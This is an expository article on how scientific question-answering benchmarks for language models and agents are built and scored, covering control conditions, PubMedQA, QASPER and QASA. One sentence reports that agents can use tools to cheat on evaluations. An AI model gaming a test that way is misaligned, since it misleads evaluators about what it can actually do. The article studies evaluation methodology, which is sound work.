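# Tool use and cross-document integration in scientific question-answering benchmarks for LLM agents

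## What a scientific question-answering benchmark can and cannot measure

A scientific question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions about research papers, with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use it to compare large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by giving every model the same questions. They use each model's score, usually a percentage, to estimate something they cannot observe directly, such as how well the model understands scientific writing.

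In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the trait behind it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to 445 LLM benchmarks and found a weakness in almost every one. It describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In a scientific benchmark, the task may be answering questions about an abstract, while people take the score as evidence that a model can do research. A researcher also has to find the right papers, open them, run calculations and compare what different authors reported.

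### Benchmark items and agent tasks

A typical benchmark item consists of a question, a supplied context (the text or images that the model receives with the question) and a reference answer, which the benchmark counts as correct. Many datasets also mark the evidence, meaning the passages, figures or tables that support the reference answer. In PubMedQA, a biomedical benchmark from 2019, the supplied context is one abstract. In a fixed-context benchmark, the supplied context contains everything needed to answer the question, so the model only has to read and answer.

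An LLM agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it chooses an action, receives the result and then chooses the next action. Most of its actions are tool calls, which are requests to outside software such as a search engine, a PDF parser, a database or a code interpreter. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions, memory and limits. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes agent evaluations as tests of whether models can use tools in a feedback loop over many turns. For example, *PaperArena* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a question and one paper as a PDF, and the agent calls tools until it is ready to answer.

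In an invented example, a 2025 paper reports that a new wheat variety yielded 4.2 tonnes per hectare in a trial in the Kenyan highlands, and cites a 2019 paper that measured 3.5 tonnes per hectare for an older variety at the same sites. The benchmark question is by what percentage the new variety out-yields the old one. In a fixed-context version, the model's input includes the relevant passages of both papers, and the model reads off the two numbers and answers 20%. In an agent version, the model gets the question and the 2025 paper. It calls a PDF parser to read the file, finds the citation, calls a search engine to locate the 2019 paper, parses that too, and then does the division, perhaps with a code interpreter. The ordered list of these calls is the tool chain.

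The agent version is closer to what a researcher does, but its score is harder to interpret. A wrong answer may come from a failed search, a garbled PDF, a misread table or bad arithmetic, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that mistakes can propagate and compound over many turns. The score also depends on both the model and the harness. Agents can also use tools to cheat, as CAISI and other evaluators have seen in practice. When a model fails on a fixed-context item, by contrast, the failure lies in reading, reasoning or background knowledge. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark authors to measure only the intended phenomenon, and by that standard a fixed context is a sensible design for a test of reading, but the score should not be taken as evidence about searching or tool use.

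### Five abilities and one pair of papers

The wheat papers are enough to illustrate the abilities that scientific benchmarks may or may not test.

| Ability | What it involves | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Single-paper answering | Finding or inferring an answer from one paper | At how many sites did the 2025 trial take place? |
| Multimodal reading | Using figures, charts or tables as well as running text | In the 2025 paper's chart of yield against rainfall, at what rainfall do the two lines cross? |
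| Multi-step reasoning | Reaching an answer through several dependent inferences or actions | Among the 2025 sites where yield fell by more than a fifth in the dry year, which soil type is most common? |
| Tool calls | Requesting work from outside software | What is the median yield across the 4,000 plots in the 2025 paper's online data file? |
| Cross-document integration | Reaching an answer that needs facts from two or more papers | By what percentage does the new variety's yield exceed the older variety's? |

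Some authors, including Wang and colleagues, call the last of these cross-paper integration. The abilities overlap, but a question can require one without requiring the others. The soil question takes several steps (calculate each site's loss, keep the sites with large losses, count their soil types), and a model can do all of them from one paper without any tool. The data-file question needs software but concerns a single paper. The percentage question needs two papers, but it needs tools only if the model hasn't been given both.

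A question written to require two papers may be answerable from one, because authors often reprint earlier results for comparison. If the 2025 paper mentions the old variety's 3.5 tonnes next to its own 4.2, a model can answer without the 2019 paper, and the question no longer tests cross-document integration.

### When a question requires an ability

A benchmark measures an ability only if models cannot answer its questions without that ability, whatever its designers intended. Researchers test this with a control condition, in which models answer the same questions without the tools, the images or some of the documents. If the score barely changes, the models did not need what the researchers removed.

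The method is older than LLM agents. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained models that saw only the question or only the passage. A model that saw only the passage got more than half the answers right on 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a popular benchmark. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, examined HotpotQA, a collection of questions that crowd workers wrote to require two Wikipedia paragraphs. The standard format shows those two paragraphs among eight irrelevant ones. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 of the questions with one of the two intended paragraphs withheld, and the students scored 82 out of 100 for word overlap with the reference answers. Others who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87. The researchers also checked 100 HotpotQA questions by hand and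 found that only 27 needed both paragraphs.

In one of their examples, the question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve protects. The intended route is to read about the reserve, learn that the animal is the bonobo, and then look up the bonobo. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can go straight to it. Other questions contain more clues than a reader needs.

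Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) explain in *MuSiQue* why such shortcuts matter more as questions get longer. If a model answers each step correctly with probability *p*, it gets through all *k* steps with probability at most *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. If it can answer the last step without the earlier ones with probability *r*, skipping to the end can succeed with probability *r* however many steps there are. With *p* = 0.8 and three steps, the full route works at most 51% of the time, so a model that can guess the last step 60% of the time does better by skipping. Trivedi and colleagues therefore built their questions by chaining simple ones and filtering the chains. They deleted the earlier answer from each dependent step, gave the rest to a strong question-answering model, and discarded the pair if the model still answered correctly. They also checked that the model could not answer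 the steps without any text. A model that reads one paragraph at a time scored about 30 points lower on the resulting dataset than on earlier datasets of the kind.

Images need the same check. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran four leading models on six visual benchmarks, three of them medical, without the images. The models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy. That ratio includes lucky guesses, so it somewhat exaggerates the problem for benchmarks with few answer options. Still, Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, and it beat both the leading multimodal models and the average radiologist on held-out questions. Other benchmarks depend more on their images. *KMMMU* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on its Korean exam-style questions fell from 45.2% to 20.4% without the images,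 though that still leaves a fair number of items that text alone can solve.

The most informative controls for search tools come from *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which builds on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard questions that people normally have to search the web to answer. Without any tools, one model still answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions in at least one of four attempts. *LiveBrowseComp* then introduced 335 new questions about obscure events from the previous 90 days, and no model tested reached 2% on them without tools. The new questions therefore require search for the models tested, but later models may learn the answers in training, so the control has to be repeated for each new model.

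In a further experiment, the same researchers left the search engine running but deleted every document that supported the right answer. Six models averaged 6.2% in this condition, against 26.1% with no search at all. The models could therefore answer about a quarter of the questions without searching, and fruitless searching made them less accurate. If the experiment with deleted documents had been the only control, the questions would have seemed to depend almost entirely on those documents.

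Removing a tool can also mislead because many tools both perform a task and reveal information. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that answers questions from databases. One of its tools translates requests into database code, which also reveals the names of the database's tables and columns. For one model and one type of database, removing this tool lowered success by 6.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. When the agent instead had a lookup that revealed the names but translated nothing, success was 24.9 points higher than with neither tool and 18.3 points higher than with the original tool. The names helped and the translation itself did harm, but removing the original tool measured only their combined effect. Similarly, removing a PDF parser in a scientific benchmark also removes the agent's access to the paper.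 Only a run with the paper's text pasted in can show whether the questions need skill with the parser or just the contents of the paper.

### Questions that do not require tools

Most benchmarks that do not require tools can still be run with them. On a fixed-context benchmark, for example, a researcher can give a model a search engine and a code interpreter and ask it about a single abstract. The tools may even raise the score, for instance by doing the arithmetic. But the benchmark cannot show that the model uses tools well, because a model that ignored them could have scored just as high.

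Tools can also distract an agent, so the effect of merely offering one is worth testing. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) sets out a design that asks a question that does not need a certain tool, once without the tool and once with it available, and changes nothing else. When tools do help, the gain over the score without tools is a better measure of their contribution than the score with them. In *SciAgentGym*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 solved 41.3% of their science tasks with tools and 32.3% without, a gain of nine percentage points.

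Taking away the supplied context is a bigger change, because it can turn a reading question into a search question. On HotpotQA, Min and colleagues' model, which reads one paragraph at a time, scored 67 when it had to choose among ten paragraphs and 38 when the answer could be anywhere in Wikipedia. The questions were of the same kind, so what a question requires depends on the material supplied with it as well as on its wording. Search may also replace only part of what the context provided. When *ProfBench* (2025) removed the documents that accompany its professional tasks, the scores of two OpenAI models fell by 9.4% to 11.9%. Letting the models search the web, where all the documents were available, recovered 4.1% to 7.0%.

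Some questions about a supplied paper must be rewritten before they can be used in a search benchmark, though. A reader who has the 2025 wheat paper can answer "At how many sites did the trial take place?", but someone with only a search engine cannot, because the question does not say which trial.

### Scoring the answers

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of questions that the model answers correctly. It suits yes/no and multiple-choice questions, which have clear correct answers. Accuracy is subject to sampling error. On 200 questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so one model's small lead over another may be due to chance. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

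Answers in free text need a rule for deciding what is correct. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks used exact match for at least some of their scoring, which gives credit only when the answer and the reference answer are the same. Word-overlap F1 is more lenient. *SQuAD* (2016), a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages, used both, and *BOS Summary* (2026) spells out the F1 calculation. After converting both answers to lower case and dropping punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", one counts the words they share. Precision (*P*) is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the model's answer. Recall (*R*) is the number of shared words divided by the number in the reference answer. Then

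F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Suppose the question is where the wheat trial took place, and the reference answer is "the dry highlands of northern Kenya", which has five words once "the" is removed. A model that answers "northern Kenya" has both of its words right, so *P* = 1, but it has only two of the five reference words, so *R* = 0.4 and F1 is 0.57. Another model answers "the dry highlands of southern Kenya". Four of its five words match the reference, so *P*, *R* and F1 are all 0.80. The wrong answer scores higher than the correct but shorter one, and both score zero on exact match. An average F1 of 60 out of 100 therefore does not mean that 60% of the answers were right. A score of 100 is not a realistic ceiling either. *SQuAD* scored one person's answers against other people's and reported 86.8 for F1 and 77.0 for exact match, with most mismatches caused by people including or leaving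 out inessential words.

Newer benchmarks often use an LLM judge instead, a language model that reads the question, the answer and usually the reference answer and decides whether they match. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared exact match, F1 and three judge models with human verdicts on 1,288 answers. The correlation was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best judge model. Two of the researchers supplied the human verdicts, with one person judging each answer, so the exact figures are open to some doubt, but even the weakest judge model correlated much better with the human verdicts than F1 did.

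Judges are most reliable on short, definite answers. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a judge agreed with rule-based marking in 99.3% of about 70,000 cases where the answer was a whole number. Ho and colleagues found that judges had more trouble with answers such as job titles, where it is less clear which answers are equivalent. The reference answer can also cause errors. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges without a reference answer tend to give credit for wrong answers, and judges that rely on one reproduce its gaps. If the 2025 paper attributes the poor harvest at one site to both late rain and a fungus, and the reference answer mentions only the rain, a judge may well mark "a fungus" wrong. Averaging several judges' scores does not help, since they all use the same incomplete reference.

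## 2019: PubMedQA and questions about one abstract

Many medical papers have a question as their title, such as "Do preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation after coronary artery bypass grafting?" (2011). Statins are drugs that lower cholesterol, and atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that often follows heart surgery. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) built the *PubMedQA* benchmark from such titles. The model reads the question and the paper's abstract without its conclusion, and answers yes, no or maybe. Researchers still use it to compare medical language models seven years later.

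### From article title to benchmark item

Jin and colleagues found about 760,000 articles with questions as titles on PubMed, a search engine for biomedical papers. About 120,000 of these had structured abstracts, which have headings such as "Methods", "Results" and "Conclusions". The headings make it easy to turn an abstract into a benchmark item. The title becomes the question, and everything before the conclusion becomes the context, which is about 240 words long on average. The conclusion becomes the "long answer", which is available to models in training but not in the test. The long answer for the statin paper is that the treatment "seems to reduce" atrial fibrillation.

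Jin and colleagues chose to have models answer with a one-word label rather than write the conclusion, because authors phrase their conclusions in too many ways.

Two medical students supplied the labels. They first discarded about half of the 2,173 titles they considered because yes, no or maybe could not answer them, as with "what" questions and choices between alternatives. For each remaining item, one annotator read the question, the context and the conclusion, while the other read only the question and the context. If their labels matched, that label became the reference answer. Otherwise they discussed the item and dropped it if they still disagreed. The annotator who saw the conclusion mostly had to reduce it to one word, while the other had to infer the answer from the results, as a model does. The procedure therefore also produced a human score to compare models with.

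The two students labelled 1,000 items, of which 500 form the test set. The other 500 were too few to train the models of 2019, so Jin and colleagues added two larger subsets.

| Subset | Items | Source of the questions | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 1,000 | Question titles | By the annotators: 55.2% yes, 33.8% no, 11.0% maybe |
| Unlabelled | 61,200 | Question titles that passed a simple filter | None |
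| Generated | 211,300 | Statement titles that a program turned into questions | Automatic: 92.8% yes, 7.2% no |

For the generated subset, the program turned a title such as "Spontaneous electrocardiogram alterations predict ventricular fibrillation in Brugada syndrome" into a question by putting "Do" in front. It labelled the question "yes", or "no" if the title contained a negation. These labels are used only for training, since they are crude and heavily skewed towards "yes" because authors rarely put a negative finding in a title.

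The annotators also needed a rule for "maybe", since almost any medical question could be answered "it depends". They labelled an item "yes" if the paper's results supported that answer, which Jin and colleagues stress is "not universal but context-dependent". For a question about whether patients benefit from a drug, the annotators chose "yes" if the treated and untreated groups differed significantly and "no" if they didn't. They used "maybe" only when the answer was yes under some conditions and no under others, or when the question in the title covered several treatments and only some of them worked.

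Under this rule, "maybe" does not mean the evidence is weak. A study too small to detect a real benefit gets a "no", although a statistician would call it inconclusive.

### What the questions test

Jin and colleagues analysed what kind of reasoning 200 of the labelled items require. Of these, 57.5% involve comparing groups, such as treated and untreated patients. Most of the others involve statistics about a single group or its subgroups. Overall, 96.5% require reasoning about quantities, which the researchers present as the benchmark's distinguishing feature.

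The reasoning is often simpler than one would expect from that figure. In 75.5% of the sampled items, the abstract also contains a written interpretation of the numbers. The statin abstract reports atrial fibrillation rates of 16% with statins and 33% without, but it also describes the rate as "significantly lower" in the statin group, so a model can answer "yes" from that phrase without using the percentages. Only 21% of the items have numbers with no such interpretation, and these are a better test of whether a model can draw a conclusion from data.

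### Accuracy and macro-F1

The best model in 2019 was BioBERT, a small language model trained on biomedical text. It reached 68.1% accuracy on the test set when Jin and colleagues trained it on the larger subsets as well as the labelled items. When they used the labelled items alone, it scored about 57%, hardly better than the 55.2% from answering "yes" every time. The annotator who had not seen the conclusions scored 78.0%.

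Favouring the most common answer can inflate a system's accuracy, so Jin and colleagues also reported macro-F1. It uses the same formula as word-overlap F1, but counts test items instead of words and gives each label its own score. For "yes", precision is the share of the system's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the true "yes" items that it finds. F1 combines the two. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for "yes", "no" and "maybe", so the rare label counts as much as the common one.

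The test set has 276 "yes" items, 169 "no" items and 55 "maybe" items. A program that always answers "yes" is right on 276 of 500, so its precision for "yes" is 0.552. It finds every "yes" item, so its recall is 1. Then

F1 for "yes" = 2 × 0.552 × 1 / (0.552 + 1) = 0.711.

Always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 0.711 for "yes" and zero for both "no" and "maybe", so the macro-F1 is (0.711 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.237, or 23.7 out of 100. BioBERT scored 52.7 and the annotator 72.2.

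Accuracy and macro-F1 can rank a system and a person differently. On the official PubMedQA leaderboard, a Microsoft system from January 2023 beats the annotator on accuracy, by 79.6% to 78.0%, but its macro-F1 is only 55.8. A system would get about that score if it never answered "maybe" correctly and had an F1 of 84 on each of the other two labels. Most later entries list no macro-F1, so they may have the same weakness even though they beat the annotator on accuracy.

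### Scores in 2026

The highest score on the leaderboard is 82.0%, which GPT-4 reached in November 2023 with a prompting method called Medprompt. Much stronger models released since then have not done better. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, ran fourteen models on the 500 test questions in September 2026, and the best, Qwen 3.7 Plus, scored 81.6%.

The weakest of the fourteen models scored 74.8% on PubMedQA. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the same models ranged from 67.5% to 94.7%. Models of very different ability thus score within seven points of each other on PubMedQA, and with 500 questions, each score has a standard error of almost two points.

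*Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) compares GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI reasoning model, with Jev, a fast, cheap model that writes no text and only assigns a probability to each answer option. Jev scored 78.4% on PubMedQA and GPT-6 Sol scored 78.2%. Turning off GPT-6 Sol's reasoning lowered its PubMedQA score by only 1.6 points. On a benchmark of difficult diagnostic cases, however, GPT-6 Sol led Jev by 22.6 points. PubMedQA therefore barely measures whatever separates the two models in diagnosis.

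Jev got only 15 of the 55 "maybe" items right and GPT-6 Sol only 14, while Jev got about 85% of the other items right. As a result, Jev's macro-F1 was 65.4, well below the annotator's 72.2, although its accuracy was slightly higher. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho conclude that the models seldom recognise inconclusive evidence. The annotation rule supports a narrower reading, because "maybe" marks mixed results, and a model that has not learned this convention has to guess at the boundary between "yes" and "maybe".

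A score of 100% is not a realistic target, since even the annotator who had read the abstracts' conclusions matched the final labels on only 90.4% of the test items. When the two annotators agreed at first, both counted as correct, so every error by either of them marks an item on which they initially disagreed. One made errors on 22.0% of the items and the other on 9.6%, so they initially disagreed on between 22% and 32% of the test set. They settled those items through discussion, but another pair of annotators might have settled some of them differently.

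Jin and colleagues estimated that as few as 1% of the labels might be wrong. They multiplied the two annotators' error rates and halved the result, which assumes the annotators made their mistakes independently. Two students with similar training, applying the same rule, may well have made some of the same mistakes. If 90% is a practical ceiling, the best models are eight or nine points below it, and an unknown part of that gap is due to the labels.

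Memorisation could inflate the scores, since the questions, the labels and the conclusions removed from the abstracts are all public. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for memorisation on other benchmarks by showing a model only the answer options and asking it to reconstruct the question. This test cannot work for PubMedQA because every question has the same options. However, scores have stayed near 80% for three years, which suggests that models have not simply memorised the labels.

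### What a single abstract leaves out

The results in each abstract were written to answer the question in its title. Jin and colleagues count this as a strength because it guarantees that the context is relevant, and for a reading test they are right. But each question comes with only one abstract, so a model never has to find a paper, pick the relevant one out of several, read figures or tables, or reconcile two papers that disagree. An agent with a search engine could also look up the missing conclusion. BioASQ, an older biomedical competition, does include a task of finding the papers.

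The statin item shows what a question about one abstract leaves out. Its reference answer, "yes", rests on 221 patients who had bypass surgery at one hospital between 2004 and 2007. Those who took statins before the operation developed atrial fibrillation half as often as the others (p = 0.005). Patients who take statins may differ from those who do not in other ways that affect the heart. The analysis adjusted for some of these differences, but only a randomised trial can account for those that nobody measured.

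A 2015 Cochrane review pooled the randomised trials available by then, most of them small, and found that statins before heart surgery reduced atrial fibrillation. The STICS trial, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2016, found no detectable difference. Its investigators randomly assigned 1,922 patients due for elective heart surgery to the statin rosuvastatin or a placebo, and atrial fibrillation followed in 21.1% of the statin group and 20.5% of the placebo group.

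The patients in STICS took the trial drug for only a few days before surgery, so the trial provides little evidence about people who have taken statins for years. But a doctor deciding whether to start a patient on statins before an operation would give it far more weight than the 2011 paper, and would probably answer "no". The benchmark's "yes" is still correct as a reading of the abstract. To reach the doctor's answer, a model would have to find the later trial and decide which study to trust.

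### PubMedQA without the abstract

A later variant of PubMedQA removes the abstract, so a system gets only the question and must look for evidence itself. It is part of MIRAGE, a collection of 7,663 medical questions for testing retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a body of documents and adds the best passages to the model's input. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025) reports that the toolkit accompanying MIRAGE can search 23.9 million PubMed abstracts, 18 medical textbooks, StatPearls clinical reference articles, and Wikipedia.

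The task depends on which documents the system searches. If it searches PubMed, it may find the abstract that the question came from, including the conclusion. It then has the same information as the annotator who scored 90.4%, and the task mainly tests whether it can find a paper from its title. If it searches textbooks, it probably won't find the original study and will have to answer from general medical knowledge.

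In *SEMA-RAG*, Huang, Chen and Cheng (2026) searched textbooks and StatPearls. Their system is a simple LLM agent with one tool, and the same language model plays three roles. As interpreter, it extracts the medical terms and conditions from the question and writes a search query. As explorer, it receives the 16 closest passages and judges whether they are sufficient. If they are not, it writes three more queries aimed at the gaps, with a limit of two rounds of search. As arbiter, it sorts the evidence, notes any conflicts and picks an answer. Huang and colleagues compared this system with the same models answering from memory and with MedRAG, the toolkit's own method, which searches once.

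| Model | From memory | MedRAG | SEMA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.4% | 44.6% | 59.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 53.6% | 52.6% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3 Coder Plus | 47.2% | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.2% | 44.2% | 59.2% |
| GLM-4.0 Flash | 40.0% | 46.8% | 51.2% |

The memory column also serves as a control for the original benchmark. Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning or Knowledge* that medical benchmarks, including PubMedQA, mix questions that need multi-step reasoning with questions that a model can answer by recall. But without the abstract, none of these five models did as well as a program that always answers "yes". The questions seem to require the abstract, at least for these models, though newer ones may remember more.

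Repeated search helped every model. With DeepSeek-V3.1, limiting the system to one round of search lowered its score from 59.2% to 50.8%. The results are still poor. Always answering "yes" would score 55.2%, only four points below the best result, and GLM-4.0 Flash scored below 55.2% even with the full system. However, the models were not told that most of the answers were "yes".

Part of the trouble may be that the variant keeps the original reference answers, which are based on one paper's conclusion and so are fair only if the question is about that paper. With the abstract in view, the statin question means "Do these results show that statins reduce atrial fibrillation?" Without it, the question is whether statins reduce atrial fibrillation at all. A system that finds STICS, weighs it sensibly and answers "no" gets no credit, while one that finds only the 2011 paper, or guesses "yes",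 is marked correct. Nobody has counted how many of the 500 test questions have a similar history, so it is unclear how much this lowers the scores.

The simplest fix is to identify the study in the question, for example by asking what surgeons at a particular hospital found in their patients from 2004 to 2007. It would then be fair again to expect an answer based on a single paper, and the question would test search, though it would not test judgement.

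Another option is to take the reference answers from systematic reviews, which combine all the studies of a question that meet set criteria. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) tested GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini this way, and GPT-5 scored only slightly higher. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from about 50% on reviews with fewer than ten citations to nearly 80% on those with more than a hundred. The model may have remembered the highly cited reviews from training, or those reviews may have clearer answers. Reviews also go out of date. A benchmark built on the 2015 Cochrane review would have given "yes" as the answer to the statin question, a year before STICS.

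A benchmark can also make the disagreement part of the question. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026) has 3,602 questions, each with a fixed set of about four abstracts. The reference label records whether the abstracts are compatible, only appear to conflict, actually conflict, or give too little evidence to answer. Two domain reviewers checked each item against the abstracts and agreed with each other about 88% of the time. The statin paper and STICS would suit such an item, and the model would have to compare how the two studies were done. It would still receive both abstracts with the question, so this too is a fixed-context benchmark and doesn't test search.

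## 2021 to 2023: QASPER and questions about one full paper

Readers of an abstract usually have questions that only the rest of the paper can answer, such as which datasets the researchers used or what they compared their method with. Dasigi, Lo and colleagues (2021) collected such questions to build the QASPER benchmark, which they describe in *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers*. All the papers are about natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. QASPER supplies the full text of one paper, rather than one abstract as PubMedQA does.

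### Separate people for questions and answers

Dasigi and colleagues recruited graduate students and freelancers who regularly read NLP papers, and paid them about $25 an hour. One group of 25 wrote the questions. They searched a collection of 18,000 papers for topics that interested them, saw only titles and abstracts, and asked questions that the abstract didn't answer but the paper probably would. In 94% of cases, the writer had never seen the abstract before. The writers therefore didn't know the answers and couldn't copy the wording of the passages that contained them.

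A second group of 51 people answered the questions. They had the full text with its figures and tables, and first decided whether the paper contained an answer. If it did, they marked the smallest set of paragraphs, figures or tables needed to answer the question, preferring text to figures when either was enough, and then wrote a short answer. QASPER has 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers. Many questions went to more than one person, so there are 7,993 answers, of four types.

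| Type | Share of answers | Example question | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive (copied from the paper) | 51.8% | How is the text segmented? | "dividing documents into chunks before processing" |
| Abstractive (in the annotator's words) | 24.2% | How does the proposed training framework mitigate the bias pattern? | By giving each training sample its own weight (shortened) |
| Yes/no | 13.9% | Is the model still differentiable with the extra layer? (shortened) | Yes |
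| Unanswerable | 10.2% | What language are the captions in? | Unanswerable |

Dasigi and colleagues also sorted 200 of the questions by how specific they were. Two-thirds made sense only for the paper they were asked about. The other third, such as "What datasets do they use?", would fit most papers in the field.

### Results in 2021

The main score, Answer-F1, is the word-overlap F1 used for *SQuAD*. If a question has several reference answers, the model gets the score for the one it matches best. "Yes", "No" and "Unanswerable" count as one-word answers.

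In 2021 most language models could read only 512 or 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, far fewer than a paper contains. Dasigi and colleagues used the Longformer-Encoder-Decoder (LED), which reads up to 16,000 tokens, enough to fit 99% of the papers in full. LED reads only text, so they left out the 13% of questions that need a figure or table. The scores below are for the test set.

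| What the model received | Extractive | Abstractive | Yes/no | Unanswerable | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 5.9 | 7.4 | 66.4 | 66.7 | 22.5 |
| Question and abstract | 8.0 | 8.3 | 63.4 | 62.5 | 22.3 |
| Question and full text | 31.0 | 15.8 | 70.3 | 26.2 | 32.8 |
| Question and marked evidence | 54.2 | 25.0 | – | – | 45.0 |
| Humans (at least) | 58.9 | 39.7 | 79.0 | 69.4 | 60.9 |

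In the first row, a control condition, LED received no text but still scored 22.5, mostly by guessing "yes", "no" and "unanswerable". It scored almost nothing on the extractive and abstractive questions, which make up three-quarters of the answers, so those questions do require the paper. Adding the abstract did not improve the score, as expected if the question writers followed their instructions.

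Giving LED the full text raised its overall score by ten points, the net result of a fivefold rise in its extractive score and a 40-point drop in its score on unanswerable questions. A model given a whole paper will often find something that looks like an answer, whereas one given no text can safely answer "unanswerable".

The human score is a lower bound on human performance for two reasons. Dasigi and colleagues compared each person's answer with fewer reference answers than they used for each model answer, which lowers the chance of a good match. The annotators were also practitioners rather than leading researchers.

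### How much of the gap was due to finding the evidence

A model may score below human readers because it doesn't find the right paragraphs, or because it finds them but answers badly. To separate these causes, Dasigi and colleagues gave models only the evidence that annotators had marked. LED's score rose from 32.8 to 45.0. Two larger models that couldn't read whole papers scored 60.0 and 61.4, about the same as the human minimum. Dasigi and colleagues concluded that better selection of evidence could close most of the gap.

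That conclusion fits extractive answers much better than abstractive ones. On extractive answers, the marked evidence closed more than four-fifths of the gap between LED's full-text score and the human score. On abstractive answers, it closed less than two-fifths of the gap, and the larger models, at about 29, were still more than ten points below the humans. Finding the right paragraph was therefore most of the difficulty when the model could copy the answer from it, but not when the model had to compose the answer. The overall scores in this experiment are also somewhat too high, because unanswerable questions have no marked evidence, so the empty input reveals that they are unanswerable.

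### Scores in 2026

Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) tested GPT-5 on 200 QASPER questions in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, giving it the right paper for each question. GPT-5 scored 50.6 under the official scoring rules, ten points below the 2021 lower bound on human performance.

F1 scores are not enough to conclude that GPT-5 reads papers worse than the freelancers did, because a correct answer loses points when its length or wording differs from the reference. For example, one QASPER question asks how many tags are in a tag set, and the reference answer is "200 fine-grained categories". The answer "200" is correct but gets an F1 of only 0.5. The annotators all learned the task from the same tutorials, which probably made their answers more alike in length and wording.

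Other results from the same experiment also suggest that the score is a poor measure of ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.3, and Qwen3-14B, a far smaller open model, scored 44.6. Gupta and colleagues used a slightly different F1 for these two models, so their scores are comparable with each other but not with GPT-5's. The difference is within the margin of error, but Sonnet should have been well ahead on a good test of reading. The same problem would affect models newer than GPT-5, and an LLM judge would compare them better.

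### Several paragraphs or several steps

Dasigi and colleagues present QASPER as a test of complex reasoning across a whole document. Their main evidence is that 55.5% of the answers that rest on text alone cite more than one paragraph. (Their introduction gives this as a share of the questions, but their analysis shows that it is a share of these answers.) In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026) recounted by question. They excluded questions that were unanswerable, had no marked evidence or had purely numeric answers. Among the remaining 4,303 questions, 43% had marked evidence in several paragraphs.

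Neither figure shows how many questions need multi-step reasoning, because a question can draw on two paragraphs without linking them. If one paragraph names three evaluation metrics and another names two more, a reader only has to join the lists. Other questions do require a link, such as the example that opens the QASPER paper, which asks about the baselines, the simple methods that a new one has to beat. To tell what the baselines do, a reader has to connect two facts from different sections, that the dataset comes with documents already ranked and that the baselines choose from those documents.

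Withholding one of the marked paragraphs, as Min and colleagues did for HotpotQA, would show whether the score depends on combining them. Dasigi and colleagues did not run this control, but a later experiment comes close. In *Detect, Retrieve, Comprehend*, McDonald, Tsan and colleagues (2022) built a system that ranks a paper's paragraphs by relevance and answers from the top one alone. It scored 40.2 F1 on the answerable questions, while LED, which they retrained on the same questions and which read the whole paper, scored 33.0. This doesn't prove that one paragraph is enough, because the one-paragraph system used a larger model to write the answer and F1 gives partial credit for half an answer. But it would be surprising for a system that can't combine paragraphs to beat one that can if most of the score depended on combining them.

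### QASA and ArgSciChat

In *QASA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) argued that QASPER's questions were shallow because the people who wrote them had read only the abstract, and such readers mostly ask for missing details. Pramanick, Chellappa and Venugopalan (2024) made the same criticism in *SPIQA*, a benchmark that reuses the QASPER and QASA questions that involve figures and tables.

QASA has 1,798 questions about 112 papers on artificial intelligence and machine learning. The question writers read the whole paper or skimmed some of its sections, and 17 authors wrote questions about their own work. Lee and colleagues first asked ten people to think aloud as they read, then defined three types of question based on the 127 that came up.

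| Type | Share | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | 30.7% | Facts and basic concepts in the text |
| Testing | 30.0% | Examples, quantities and comparisons |
| Deep | 39.4% | Causes, purposes, procedures and reasons |

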